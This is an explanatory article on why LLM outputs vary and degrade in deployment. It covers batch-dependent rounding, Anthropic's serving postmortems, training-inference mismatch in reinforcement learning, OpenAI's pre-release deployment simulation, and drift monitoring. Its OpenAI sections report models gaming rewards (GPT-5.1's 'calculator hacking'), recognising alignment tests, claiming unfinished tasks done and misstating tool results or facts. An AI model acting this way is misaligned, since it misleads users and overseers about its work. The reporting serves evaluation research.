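Computers store most fractions and very large numbers approximately, so the order in which they add numbers can change the sum. In ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because neighbouring 64-bit numbers near 10²⁰ are 16,384 apart and adding 0.1 changes nothing. Doing the subtraction first, as in 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰), gives 0.1. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines in September 2025, gives a less extreme example. Eight numbers that cancel to exactly zero produced 102 different sums, all tiny, when a program added them in 10,000 random orders.

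The usual forward pass of a language model contains no step in which a GPU's cores add their results as they finish, in an unpredictable order. If the server processes exactly the same set of requests again, it gets exactly the same numbers. Thinking Machines therefore reject the common explanation that a language model's outputs vary because of such steps.

The number of requests in a batch can change how the processor's cores divide up the arithmetic. Each core can add up a whole sum by itself when the batch is large, but a small batch would leave some cores idle, so the program splits each sum between several cores and then combines the parts. Splitting a sum can change the result because the computer rounds after each addition. Suppose it keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4, 4 and 4. One core working from left to right gets 1,000 each time, because 1,004 rounds to 1,000.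 If two cores share the work, one adds 1,000 and 4 and gets 1,000 after rounding, while the other adds 4 and 4 and gets 8. Their total of 1,008 rounds to 1,010. The size of the batch depends on how many other people are using the service, so a user's answer can depend on strangers' requests even though no information passes between the requests.

To measure the effect, Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model. The temperature was zero, so sampling added no randomness, and each answer was 1,000 tokens long. The model produced 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

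A tiny numerical difference matters only when the two highest scores are almost equal. Once it changes one token, every later token has a different context, and the texts can become increasingly different. Both birthplaces are correct, since Queens is part of New York City, so the experiment measures how much answers vary, not any loss of accuracy. But a developer who compares two versions of a model on a few hundred questions may mistake this variation for an improvement.

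The remedy is to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. The three transformer operations that need this change are normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention. In attention, for example, the program splits 1,000 stored tokens into parts of a fixed size, such as three of 256 and one of 232, rather than into as many equal parts as there are idle cores. With these changes, all 1,000 answers were identical.

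Fixing the order made the software slower. The standard software took 26 seconds to generate 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens from an 8-billion-weight model on one GPU. The first version with a fixed order took 55 seconds, and a version with better attention code took 42, or 62% longer than the standard software. Thinking Machines had put little work into making the code fast, so the slowdown could probably be reduced. Identical answers may not be worth even a small slowdown for most chat services, but they are valuable to someone trying to reproduce a fault.

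### Three faults at Anthropic in 2025

A server can also have faults, whereas rounding differences are normal even when it is working properly. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that overlapped in August and September 2025 and made Claude's answers worse. Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium processors, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Each type needs its own optimisations, so a fault can affect only one type.

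The routing fault began on 5 August, when the software that distributes requests started sending some short Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for a forthcoming context window of one million tokens. At first this affected 0.8% of the model's requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic balanced load between servers raised the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.

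A fault that affects a small share of requests can affect a large share of users. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. If each message had a separate 0.8% chance of being misrouted, a person would have a 30% chance of at least one error after 45 messages. The chances were not independent, however, because the routing tended to keep a conversation on the same server, so some users got a long run of bad answers while others noticed nothing. Customers who reached Claude through other companies' platforms were much less affected, with misrouting peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's platform and staying below 0.0004% on Google's. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September and finished extending it to all platforms on 18 September.

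The second fault began on 25 August, when Anthropic deployed a faulty configuration to its TPU servers. An optimisation meant to save time occasionally gave a high probability to a token that should have been very unlikely, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers and obvious syntax errors appeared in code. The fault affected Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic reversed the change.

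The compiler fault had a longer history. A compiler translates a program into instructions for a particular processor. Anthropic's program calculated token probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler for TPUs was allowed to carry out some steps in 32 bits, which the hardware does faster. Steps that should have identified the same token as the most probable could then produce different results. As a simplified example, suppose one step calculates a highest probability of 0.4012 in 32 bits. Another step selects tokens that reach this value, but the best token's probability is stored in 16 bits as 0.4004, so that token is excluded.

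In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that the most probable token sometimes disappeared at temperature zero, and added a workaround. In late August 2025, it deployed code that dealt with the mismatch in precision, and removed the workaround because it no longer seemed necessary. But the workaround had also been hiding a separate fault. To find the most probable tokens quickly, the program used an approximate method that should have made mistakes only among the least probable ones. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, the compiled version of this method returned completely wrong results and could drop the most probable token.

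The effect on an answer can be large even when the network's scores are correct. In the earlier example about a meeting, the model gave Thursday a probability of 0.657 and Friday 0.242. If the program drops Thursday and scales up the other probabilities to sum to 1, Friday's probability becomes 0.71.

This fault was hard to reproduce because it depended on which operations ran before and after it, and even on whether the engineers had switched on their debugging tools. Anthropic confirmed it for Claude Haiku 3.5 and thinks it may also have affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. Anthropic reversed the change for all three models, then switched to an exact method and to 32-bit numbers for some steps, which was slightly less efficient.

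### Why the evaluations missed the faults

Anthropic ran benchmarks, safety tests and spot checks before each change and released it to a small group first, but none of this caught the faults. Anthropic says this was partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a stray token need not change the final result that a benchmark checks. It also says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations.

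A benchmark could plausibly miss such a fault. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server and all of those answers become wrong, the score falls by at most 0.8 points, which is less than the margin of error of about 1.4 points for a test with 1,000 questions and 95% accuracy. A fault that affects 16% of requests could show up clearly, but only if the test questions pass through the same routing as users' requests. Anthropic promised, among other changes, to run its quality tests continuously on the real production systems.

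User complaints, the other source of evidence, did not point to a single cause because each fault produced different symptoms on different platforms at different rates. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. When complaints jumped on 29 August, Anthropic did not immediately connect them to that day's load-balancing change.

### Changes around an unchanged model in 2026

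In March and April 2026, users again complained that Claude had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the model. The changes affected Claude Code and two related products, but not requests that developers sent directly to the model through Anthropic's programming interface.

| Change | In force | Purpose | Result |
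|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Shorter waits | Users found the tool less intelligent |
| Old reasoning cleared from idle sessions | 26 March to 10 April | Faster, cheaper restarts | A fault cleared it again at every turn |
| Length limits added to the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Shorter answers | A 3% drop on one coding-related evaluation |

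Anthropic deliberately lowered the default effort setting from high to medium. At high effort, the model sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed to have frozen, and in internal tests it had been only slightly less capable at medium effort on most tasks. Users could switch back to high effort, but most kept the default, even after Anthropic made the setting more visible.

The caching change was meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, a fault made the program keep discarding all but the latest block of reasoning for the rest of the session. The model still had access to its changes to the code but to less and less of the reasoning behind them, so it repeated itself and chose tools oddly. Because text was missing, later requests also no longer matched the cache, which probably explains why some users reached their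 usage limits sooner than expected. Human and automated code reviews had missed the fault, as had several kinds of automated test. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce, and finding the cause took more than a week.

The length instruction told the model to write at most 25 words between tool uses and 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of tests had found no harm. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of evaluations, one of which showed the 3% drop for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. This is a rare measurement of how changing only the input affects a model, but Anthropic gives no margin of error. Anthropic also singled out this evaluation because the score had fallen, so the average effect on coding may have been smaller.

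The company wrote both accounts, and outsiders cannot check them against its logs. The accounts are unusually detailed, and the company admits several mistakes in them. However, the 2025 account reports how many requests the routing fault affected but not how much worse the answers became, and the 2026 account includes measurements only for the length instruction.

### When reinforcement learning uses two programs

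A difference between two programs can also damage the weights. In reinforcement learning, developers usually generate the answers with a fast inference engine, such as the open-source program vLLM. A separate training program then recomputes the probability of every token and calculates the gradient. Both programs load the same weights, but they round numbers and order additions differently, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. Researchers call this the training-inference mismatch.

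Let q(y) be the probability of an answer y in the inference engine and p(y) its probability in the training program. The update should average over answers drawn from p, but the answers come from q. Multiplying each one by the ratio p(y)/q(y) corrects this, for the same reason as the importance weights for distribution shift:

Σ q(y) × (p(y)/q(y)) × A(y) ∇ln p(y) = Σ p(y) A(y) ∇ln p(y)

Here A(y) is the answer's reward minus the group average. The ratio for a whole answer is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If each of 5,000 tokens is 0.1% more probable in the training program, the product is 148. If the differences are the same size but random in direction, they mostly cancel, and the product is typically within about 7% of 1.

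Without a correction, the mismatch pushes the weights in directions that have nothing to do with the reward. Suppose the next token can only be A or B, and the answer has already gone wrong, so that either token leads to a multiplier of −1. Training should not favour either. If the training program gives each a probability of 0.5, raising the score z of token A raises ln p(A) at a rate of 0.5 and lowers ln p(B) at the same rate. If the inference engine produces A and B equally often, the pushes on z cancel. If it produces A 60% of the time, the average push on z is −(0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5) = −0.1, and training makes A less likely even though it is no worse than B. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026) analyse this push, known as the drift, in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*.

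Such errors can build up until training collapses, meaning the reward rises for a while and then falls sharply. When Thinking Machines trained an 8-billion-weight model without a correction, the reward collapsed partway through. Training went smoothly when the company either used importance weights or made both programs produce exactly the same numbers.

### Correcting the probability ratio

Using the exact ratio removes the bias but lets a few tokens dominate the gradient. Developers therefore limit it with a cap C, often 2 or 3:

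| Correction | Weight for ratio ρ | If ρ = 0.8 and C = 2 | If ρ = 5 and C = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Exact importance weighting | ρ | 0.8 | 5 |
| Truncated | min(ρ, C) | 0.8 | 2 |
| Masked | ρ if ρ ≤ C, otherwise 0 | 0.8 | 0 |

Truncation and masking reduce noise but bring back some bias. Developers can apply them to single tokens or to whole answers. Ratios for single tokens don't correct for the earlier part of the answer, which also came from the wrong distribution, while ratios for whole answers vary so much that they slow training.

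A fixed cap also treats tokens unevenly. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, write the ratio for a token as

ρ = p + (1 − p)e^ε

where ε is the difference between the two programs' log-odds. Suppose the odds in the training program are three times those in the engine, so e^ε = 3. A token with p = 0.5 then has a ratio of 2, while one with p = 0.99 has a ratio of only 1.02. The cap therefore acts mainly on uncertain tokens, even though they found that ε varies about as much for confident tokens as for uncertain ones. They propose a cap of 1 + λ(1 − p), which gets tighter as confidence rises. On three mixture-of-experts models, it had the highest average score on five mathematics benchmarks among the methods they compared.

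The mismatch is worse in mixture-of-experts models because a tiny rounding difference can change which experts the network uses for a token, which alters the computation in all later layers. It is also worse when the engine uses less precise numbers to save time. In *FP8-RL*, Qiu, Yu and colleagues (2026) generated answers with 8-bit numbers and computed gradients with 16-bit ones. For an 8-billion-weight model, accuracy was noticeably lower without a correction, but with truncated token ratios it closely followed a run that used 16 bits throughout. Generation was 10% to 20% faster for this model and 30% to 50% faster for a 30-billion-weight mixture-of-experts model, so a good correction can make it practical to accept a larger mismatch in return for speed.

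### What causes the collapse?

Researchers agree that different rounding in the two programs creates a mismatch, but they disagree about why it grows into a collapse. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, blame numerical precision. FP16, an older 16-bit format, has a narrower range than the usual bfloat16 but is more precise. The next number above 1 is 1.00098 in FP16 and 1.0078 in bfloat16. Switching both programs to FP16 made the mismatch, measured over whole answers, about 24 times smaller.

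They then trained a 1.5-billion-weight model on 1,460 mathematics problems it could already solve 20% to 80% of the time, so a sound method should reach nearly 100%. With bfloat16 and no correction, accuracy peaked at 73% in one training framework and 84% in another, then collapsed. Correcting with truncated token ratios only delayed the collapse. Masking whole answers prevented it and reached 95%, while FP16 reached 99% with a simple method. Training in bfloat16 but generating answers with 32-bit numbers was also stable, although generation took nearly three times as long.

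Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, argue that the cause is how the weights move during training. In their runs with a 4-billion-weight model, the mismatch rose sharply around step 300, just as accuracy collapsed, and the gradient became larger and noisier. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth kept the mismatch low, although it didn't directly change the rounding. The researchers suggest that large, noisy updates move the weights into regions where small numerical differences have bigger effects. Switching to FP16 did not prevent a similar collapse.

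Their remedy is to watch for a sudden jump in answer length, an early warning sign, and start halving the learning rate at about 1.8 times the step where the jump occurs. This worked for both models they tested, but two models are little support for such a precise rule, and the success of a lower learning rate does not prove that large updates caused the problem. Still, the failed FP16 run is strong evidence that higher precision is not always enough.

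Li and colleagues divide the mismatch into a fixed part and a moving part. If the engine still uses old weights θ_old while the training program has moved on to θ, then for each token

ln p_θ − ln q = (ln p_θ − ln p_θ_old) + (ln p_θ_old − ln q)

The first bracket is the policy lag, which comes from the training program's own updates, and the second is the numerical discrepancy, which comes from the engine. Models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights were trained for 40 steps with either an engine that used 8-bit numbers or one that kept its initial weights throughout. The numerical discrepancy stayed at about 0.02 per token, while the lag grew about a hundredfold.

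The best correction depended on the source. Score centring subtracts the average push that the engine's probabilities would produce, which removes the drift. For the smaller model, accuracy on test problems after 40 steps was:

| Correction | 8-bit engine | Engine with old weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| Truncated token ratios | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Score centring | 46.5% | 12.2% |
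| Both | 46.0% | 32.0% |

Training without either mismatch also reached 46.5%. Centring was enough for the fixed error but not for the lag, because the bias left after centring enters the next update and increases the next lag. The combined method also gives the engine fresh weights when the ratios become too uneven. On the smaller model it reached 31.7% with old weights, no better than the existing combination in the last row. The test had only 64 problems, so small differences in the table mean little.

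The fixed part of the mismatch may stay constant only in short runs, and forty steps would have been too few to show it growing. Zhang and colleagues always generated answers with the current weights, so their runs should have had no lag, yet the mismatch grew after a few hundred steps. In *Where Rounding Happens Matters*, Ke, Cai and Wang (2026) measured the discrepancy between two programs with identical weights and also saw it rise as training collapsed.

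Ke and colleagues also show that bfloat16 can be stable if both programs round in the same places. A compiler often merges several operations and keeps the intermediate results in 32 bits, whereas separate operations round each result to 16 bits. With three significant digits, 1.23 × 1.23 × 3 gives 4.53 if the program rounds after the first multiplication and 4.54 if it rounds only at the end. On the problems Qi and colleagues had used, training was stable when both programs or neither used compiled code, and collapsed when only one did.

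They then changed the training program to round numbers at the same points as the engine in three parts of the network. This prevented collapse in all four models, which had from 1.5 to 8 billion weights. Changing only the part that encodes each token's position was enough, although this change reduced the average discrepancy by just 22%, 9% and 3% in the three models they measured. So where the numbers differ seems to matter more than how much they differ on average. The experiments covered two sets of mathematics problems and one family of models, so other designs may be sensitive in other places.

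These findings conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Rounding differences start the problem, and the learning rate and the age of the engine's weights affect how much it grows. FP16 and matched rounding both reduce the rounding differences themselves, but neither is guaranteed to work for every model.

Reducing the mismatch at its source can also improve the answers users receive. Ratio corrections make the gradient right for the training program's probabilities, but users get their answers from an inference engine, whose probabilities differ. Qi and colleagues call the resulting loss the deployment gap. In their comparison, the stable bfloat16 run scored 34% on the AIME 2024 competition and the FP16 run scored 39%. Part of that difference may come from slower learning, since the bfloat16 run also used noisier ratios. The number format made little difference when the weights were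 held fixed. The same starting model scored 29.9% in bfloat16, 30.9% in FP16 and 28.4% in 32 bits.

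## How are failures in use predicted, noticed and repaired?

A benchmark score measures how often a model fails on the benchmark's questions. A developer replacing one model with another also needs to know how often the new one will fail on users' requests. The old model's logs contain such requests, so the developer can use them to forecast the new model's failure rate before the release.

### Replaying real conversations

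OpenAI's version of this idea is called Deployment Simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. The program picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model, and keeps each conversation up to that message.
2. It removes the old model's reply and everything after it, and the new model writes a reply instead.
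3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Another model grades every reply against a fixed list of misbehaviours. The share of bad replies is the forecast.
5. After the release, the same graders check real conversations with the new model.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four versions of GPT-5, held between August 2025 and March 2026. About 700,000 of them came from GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI removed identifying details and left out business customers, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed this use of their data.

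For GPT-5.4, the team forecast the rates of 20 behaviours. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment, and nine were kinds of misaligned behaviour, such as claiming to have finished a task without doing so. The team registered the forecasts publicly on 6 March 2026, then improved its software and registered final ones on 20 April. People had been using GPT-5.4 for six weeks by then, but the final forecasts were still blind because nobody on the team looked at the results until 21 April.

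| Behaviour (rate per 100,000 replies) | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing a tool's results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Stating facts it had reasoned were untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Using the browser as a calculator | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

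OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across the releases. If the true rate were 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7. GPT-5.4's worst error was a factor of 21, for the calculator behaviour.

### Did the forecasts beat simpler methods?

OpenAI's usual test consists of real prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. When the rate of a kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases, the simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, and the usual test did so in 7. Three of the usual test's six misses were for extremism, where no model had failed any of the prompts, so the test could not predict a change. With smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the usual test in 16.

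An even simpler forecast is that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. The simulation was closer than this forecast for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66). It was closer for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed substantially, but for only 3 of the other 9. The better result on the first group is less useful because a developer does not know beforehand which rates will change.

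The statistical comparison with the usual test is also fragile. The p-value was 0.135 for the first set of forecasts and 0.006 for the second. The second value rose to 0.047 after the team corrected errors it had found after seeing the results, and Williams and colleagues say the corrected figure does not count as confirmation.

To find the source of the errors, the team had GPT-5.4 answer conversations from its own users again. A faithful simulation would have reproduced the measured rates, but most of the largest errors appeared in this test too, so they came from the simulation software rather than from a change in what users asked. Without those errors, the worst error would have been about a factor of 2.5. The team suspects that the simulation generated replies with different software from the live service, and reports that it has since fixed this.

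### The calculator that looked like a search

GPT-5.1 sometimes opened its browser tool to do a sum, then behaved as if it had searched the web. OpenAI calls this calculator hacking and classes it as reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in training without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Williams and colleagues do not identify the reward responsible. One guess is that it favoured answers that used the browser, so the model could earn it by opening the browser for a sum, without searching.

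It was the only new kind of misalignment that OpenAI found in ChatGPT conversations across these releases. The team later ran its audit on a simulated release of GPT-5.1 and found the behaviour, so the audit could have warned OpenAI in time. But this is one fairly common behaviour that the team already knew about. The simulation also later forecast that the behaviour's rate would fall for GPT-5.4, but it more than tripled.

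### Tests that a model can recognise

A model may behave better when its input looks like a test, which would make test results too optimistic. OpenAI's o3 model sometimes wrote in its reasoning that a task looked like a test of alignment, and this changed how often it misbehaved. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI traces such remarks to reinforcement learning on ordinary skills. Their frequency on alignment tests rose from 2% to 20.6% during this training, although it included no alignment tests.

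Williams and colleagues compared real conversations, simulated ones and ordinary tests in three ways. First, they asked a separate copy of GPT-5.2 whether each conversation was a test. Second, they searched GPT-5.2's reasoning for remarks about being tested for alignment. Third, they searched it for metagaming, which means any reasoning about how someone might grade or supervise the answer.

| Measure | Real use | Simulation | Ordinary tests |
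|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test when asked | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Remarks about an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0% to 26.8% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84% to 76% |

Ordinary tests were often recognizable by their format, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called `solution.py`. Simulated conversations avoid this because real people wrote the messages. However, in this comparison GPT-5.2 continued its own earlier conversations. In a real forecast, the earlier replies come from a different model, which could be another clue that the conversation is a test.

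### What replay can miss

The clearest gap in testing is rare failures. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a sample of 1 million has about a 10% chance of containing it, but a service with a billion conversations a day would have about 100 such failures in that time. OpenAI says its experiments can in practice detect failures as rare as about one in 200,000 messages, and it still uses deliberate attacks and targeted tests to look for rarer ones.

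Old conversations also lack the requests that people will make once a model has a new ability or tool. Tool use is also hard to test because the new model may act differently from the old one, and letting an unreleased model edit files or send messages on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to prevent. For coding agents, OpenAI had another model simulate the tools' responses, using a copy of the code and records of past responses. A third model was then given pairs of sessions, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulator didn't have the code and records, the figure was 11.6%.

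Outsiders cannot repeat the main study because the conversations are private. The best public substitute, WildChat, is older, and forecasts made from it were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Forecasts from WildChat identified the better of two models 63.9% of the time. OpenAI built the model, supplied the data, wrote the graders and judged the result. The same graders produced both the forecast and the later measurement, so any kind of deception they fail to detect would be missing from both, and the forecast would still look accurate.

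Forecasts published in advance can be checked, at least in part. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) estimated that 99.9534% of replies would comply with the harassment policy, or about 47 violations per 100,000 replies. The rate measured later was 63.4 per 100,000. A revised forecast in April was further off, at 36.5.

Developers without suitable logs can have a language model play the users. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes this for customer-service agents. The simulated customers were far more talkative than real ones. Customers used at most 50 words in 89% of real conversations, but in only 22% of simulated ones. Scores in simulation correlated with scores in use at 0.74, but the comparison seems to have covered only four versions of the agent, too few to establish how well the method works.

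### Shadow running, small releases and randomised comparison

Live traffic can reveal problems that old logs do not contain. In shadow running, the new model receives a copy of each live request, but users see only the old model's answer. The developer can compare the two models' answers, speed and cost on current inputs without exposing anyone to the new model's mistakes. Kelly and colleagues ran a breast-screening system in London without letting it affect care, and found that its old threshold flagged too many women.

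Shadow running cannot show how people react to the new model's answers. In a chat, the user's next message responds to what the old model wrote. Running both models also takes nearly twice as much computing as running one, and operators have to block or simulate any actions the new model proposes.

In a small first release, often called a canary release, perhaps 1% of users get the new model. If errors or complaints rise, the developer sends those users back to the old one. The first group has to be large enough to meet the fault. For a fault that affects one request in 1,000, it takes about 3,000 requests to have a 95% chance of seeing it even once:

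1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.95

Someone also has to recognise the fault when it occurs. Anthropic's faults of 2025 got past this kind of first stage.

A randomised comparison, or A/B test, assigns users to the old or new model at random. Both groups are tested over the same period, so a holiday or news event is not mistaken for an effect of the model, as it could be if developers compared this week with last week. Developers usually assign each user, rather than each request, to a model so that nobody switches models in the middle of a task. An A/B test can still mislead if it uses a poor measure of quality. The sycophantic GPT-4o update did well in such a test because users liked its answers.

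Developers can combine these methods. In *CARE* (2026), a system for improving customer-service agents, a new version of an agent is first tested in a fixed simulation. The conversations from that test are then inspected, and finally the new version is compared online with the one already in use.

### Waiting for the right answer

After release, the most direct check is to compare the model's outputs with the correct labels, but these often arrive late. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of fraud, which a bank may confirm only when a customer disputes a payment, and loan defaults, which take months. In the paper's main example, a music service predicts which subscribers will leave and learns whether each prediction was right 37 days later.

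Some labels never arrive. A bank that refuses a loan cannot observe whether the applicant would have repaid it. If a hospital orders biopsies only for patients whom a network flags, patients whose cancers it misses may stay recorded as healthy. The network's measured recall is then too high, because those cancers are not counted as misses.

Even prompt labels have to be numerous. To compare accuracy p₁ in one period with p₂ in another, a developer needs about

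n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

labelled cases in each period. The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change. For a fall from 95% to 93%,

n = 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.0651) / 0.0004 ≈ 2,200.

Detecting a fall from 95% to 90% takes only about 430 cases per period, while detecting a fall to 94% takes about 8,100. If a specialist can label 100 cases a week, detecting the two-point fall to 93% takes 22 weeks of labels from the new period alone. If the developer already knows the original 95% very precisely, about 1,000 new cases are enough to detect that fall.

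Checking more often does not avoid the problem. A team that runs a separate test every week at the 5% level has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if accuracy never changes. It can reduce false alarms by setting a stricter level for each test, but it then needs more labels to detect the same fall in accuracy.

### Why a drift alarm is not a measure of accuracy

Inputs arrive without delay, so many teams monitor them instead. For a single measurement such as age, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

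D = max over x of |F_old(x) − F_new(x)|

where F(x) is the share of values no greater than x. If 40% of the old patients and 55% of the new ones are under 50, D is at least 0.15. With n values in each period, the 5% threshold is about 1.36 × √(2/n), which is 0.06 for 1,000 values and 0.002 for a million. A busy service can therefore get an alarm for a difference far too small to matter.

For images, a common method is to train a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If it succeeds on inputs it has not seen, the distributions differ. But it may succeed because of a change in colour that does not affect the original network.

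In *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, Guan and Zhou (2026) tested PathGen-CLIP, a network that compares tissue images with written descriptions, on tumour slides from five hospitals. Three hospitals used the same type of scanner and formed the reference group. The other two each used a different type, and all four measures of drift rose sharply at both.

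| | Fourth hospital | Fifth hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Drift by one distance measure (ordinary variation = 1) | about 130 | about 270 |
| Change in AUC | about −0.25 | +0.03 to +0.06 |
| Change in confidence index | −0.05 to −0.06 | +0.09 to +0.12 |

According to the distance measure in the first row, the inputs had changed twice as much at the fifth hospital, but the network did slightly better there than before. An engineer who investigated the largest alarm first would have started with the wrong hospital.

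The confidence index is the average of 2|p − 0.5|, where p is the predicted probability of a tumour. It is 0 when every p is 0.5 and 1 when every prediction is certain. It needs no labels, and it fell where accuracy fell. However, this evidence comes from only two hospitals. Guan and Zhou drew 20 batches from each hospital's pool of images, so agreement between batches from the same hospital adds little. A network can also be confidently wrong on unfamiliar inputs, in which case the index could rise as accuracy falls.

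Monitoring a network's inputs and outputs can miss concept shift, in which the correct label for the same input changes. When cardiologists lowered the threshold for high blood pressure, patients' readings stayed the same, and so did the outputs of any network trained on the old definition. Detecting the errors required labels based on the new definition.

### Has the population changed, or only the data?

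Leest and colleagues point out that the same drift can have different causes. Suppose the music service's records show more subscribers with no listening activity. People may really be listening less, which makes them more likely to leave, or a failed join between two database tables may have replaced their activity with zeros.

In an invented example, 10% of subscribers are inactive and 60% of them leave, compared with 10% of the others. Overall, 15% leave. A failed join then sets recorded activity to zero for half of all subscribers, so 55% seem inactive. Reweighting the old data to match, as for an ordinary covariate shift, gives a predicted leaving rate of 0.55 × 60% + 0.45 × 10% = 37.5%. The true rate is still 15%, because nobody's behaviour has changed.

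The remedy that Leest and colleagues propose is to reproduce each cause separately on old data with known labels:

1. Engineers use system records, such as a log of failed joins, to find out which data faults are present and how often they occur.
2. A program introduces the same faults into the old examples.
3. It reweights those examples to match the current population, using only features that the faults have not affected.
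4. It runs the model on the result and measures accuracy against the old labels.

Repeating the calculation without one of the faults gives an estimate of how much accuracy fixing that fault would restore. On the subscriber data with missing values, accuracy estimates made by assuming no change were off by 13.5 points on average. Ordinary reweighting reduced the average error to 4.9 points, and the combined method reduced it to just under 3.

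In a simulated run of twelve weeks, the most visible fault was often not the one worth repairing. In the sixth week, a join failed for many records but did the model little damage, while a changed payment code did more. In the twelfth week, correcting out-of-date activity figures would have lowered the model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall. The method missed a sharp fall in performance in the eighth week, when the share of subscribers who left nearly doubled.

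The researchers tested the method on faults they had introduced themselves, and the main experiments assumed that engineers had already identified every fault. In a real company, finding the faults may be the hardest part. The method also cannot reproduce a concept shift, because it relies on the old labels.

### When a model changes its own future data

So far, the changes have come from outside the model. A model's predictions can also change what people do, and therefore the data that it later receives. Perdomo and colleagues called this performative prediction in 2020. If θ stands for the model's weights and D(θ) for the distribution of cases that results from using it, the expected loss in use is

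PR(θ) = E_(z∼D(θ)) ℓ(z; θ)

where z is a case and ℓ its loss. The weights appear twice, because they determine both the predictions and the cases. Ordinary training treats the distribution as fixed. A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it has produced gives the same model again:

θ* = argmin_θ E_(z∼D(θ*)) ℓ(z; θ)

Suppose an app forecasts the travel time on a road, and a longer forecast sends more drivers elsewhere, so the actual time is 40 minutes minus half the forecast. A forecast of 40 minutes leads to an actual time of 20. After retraining, the app forecasts 20 minutes and the road takes 30. Further rounds of retraining give actual times of 25 and then 27.5 minutes. The forecasts settle at 26.7 minutes, where forecast and outcome agree. If each extra minute in the forecast cut the actual time by more than a minute, the forecasts would swing further from the stable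 value with every round of retraining. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges if the loss is suitably curved and the data respond weakly enough to the model.

In medicine, a correct warning can look like a false alarm in the records because doctors acted on it and prevented the harm. Suppose a network flags 100 hospital patients, of whom 40 would deteriorate without treatment. Doctors respond to the warnings and prevent 30 of those 40 cases. The records then show only 10 correct warnings, although 40 were correct when the network gave them. A new network trained on these records will learn to predict a low risk for patients with the same warning signs. If doctors rely on it, they may stop treating patients who need help.

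Vaid and colleagues simulated such effects in 2023 with records of about 130,000 critical-care admissions. Retraining a model once on data it had influenced lowered its specificity by 9% to 39% at the same sensitivity. The size of the effect depends on how often doctors act on warnings and how well the treatment works, and the researchers had to assume both. Recording every warning and treatment lets analysts estimate what would have happened without them. Withholding some warnings at random would give the cleanest evidence, but that is hard to justify once doctors believe that the warnings save lives.

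### Training on model output

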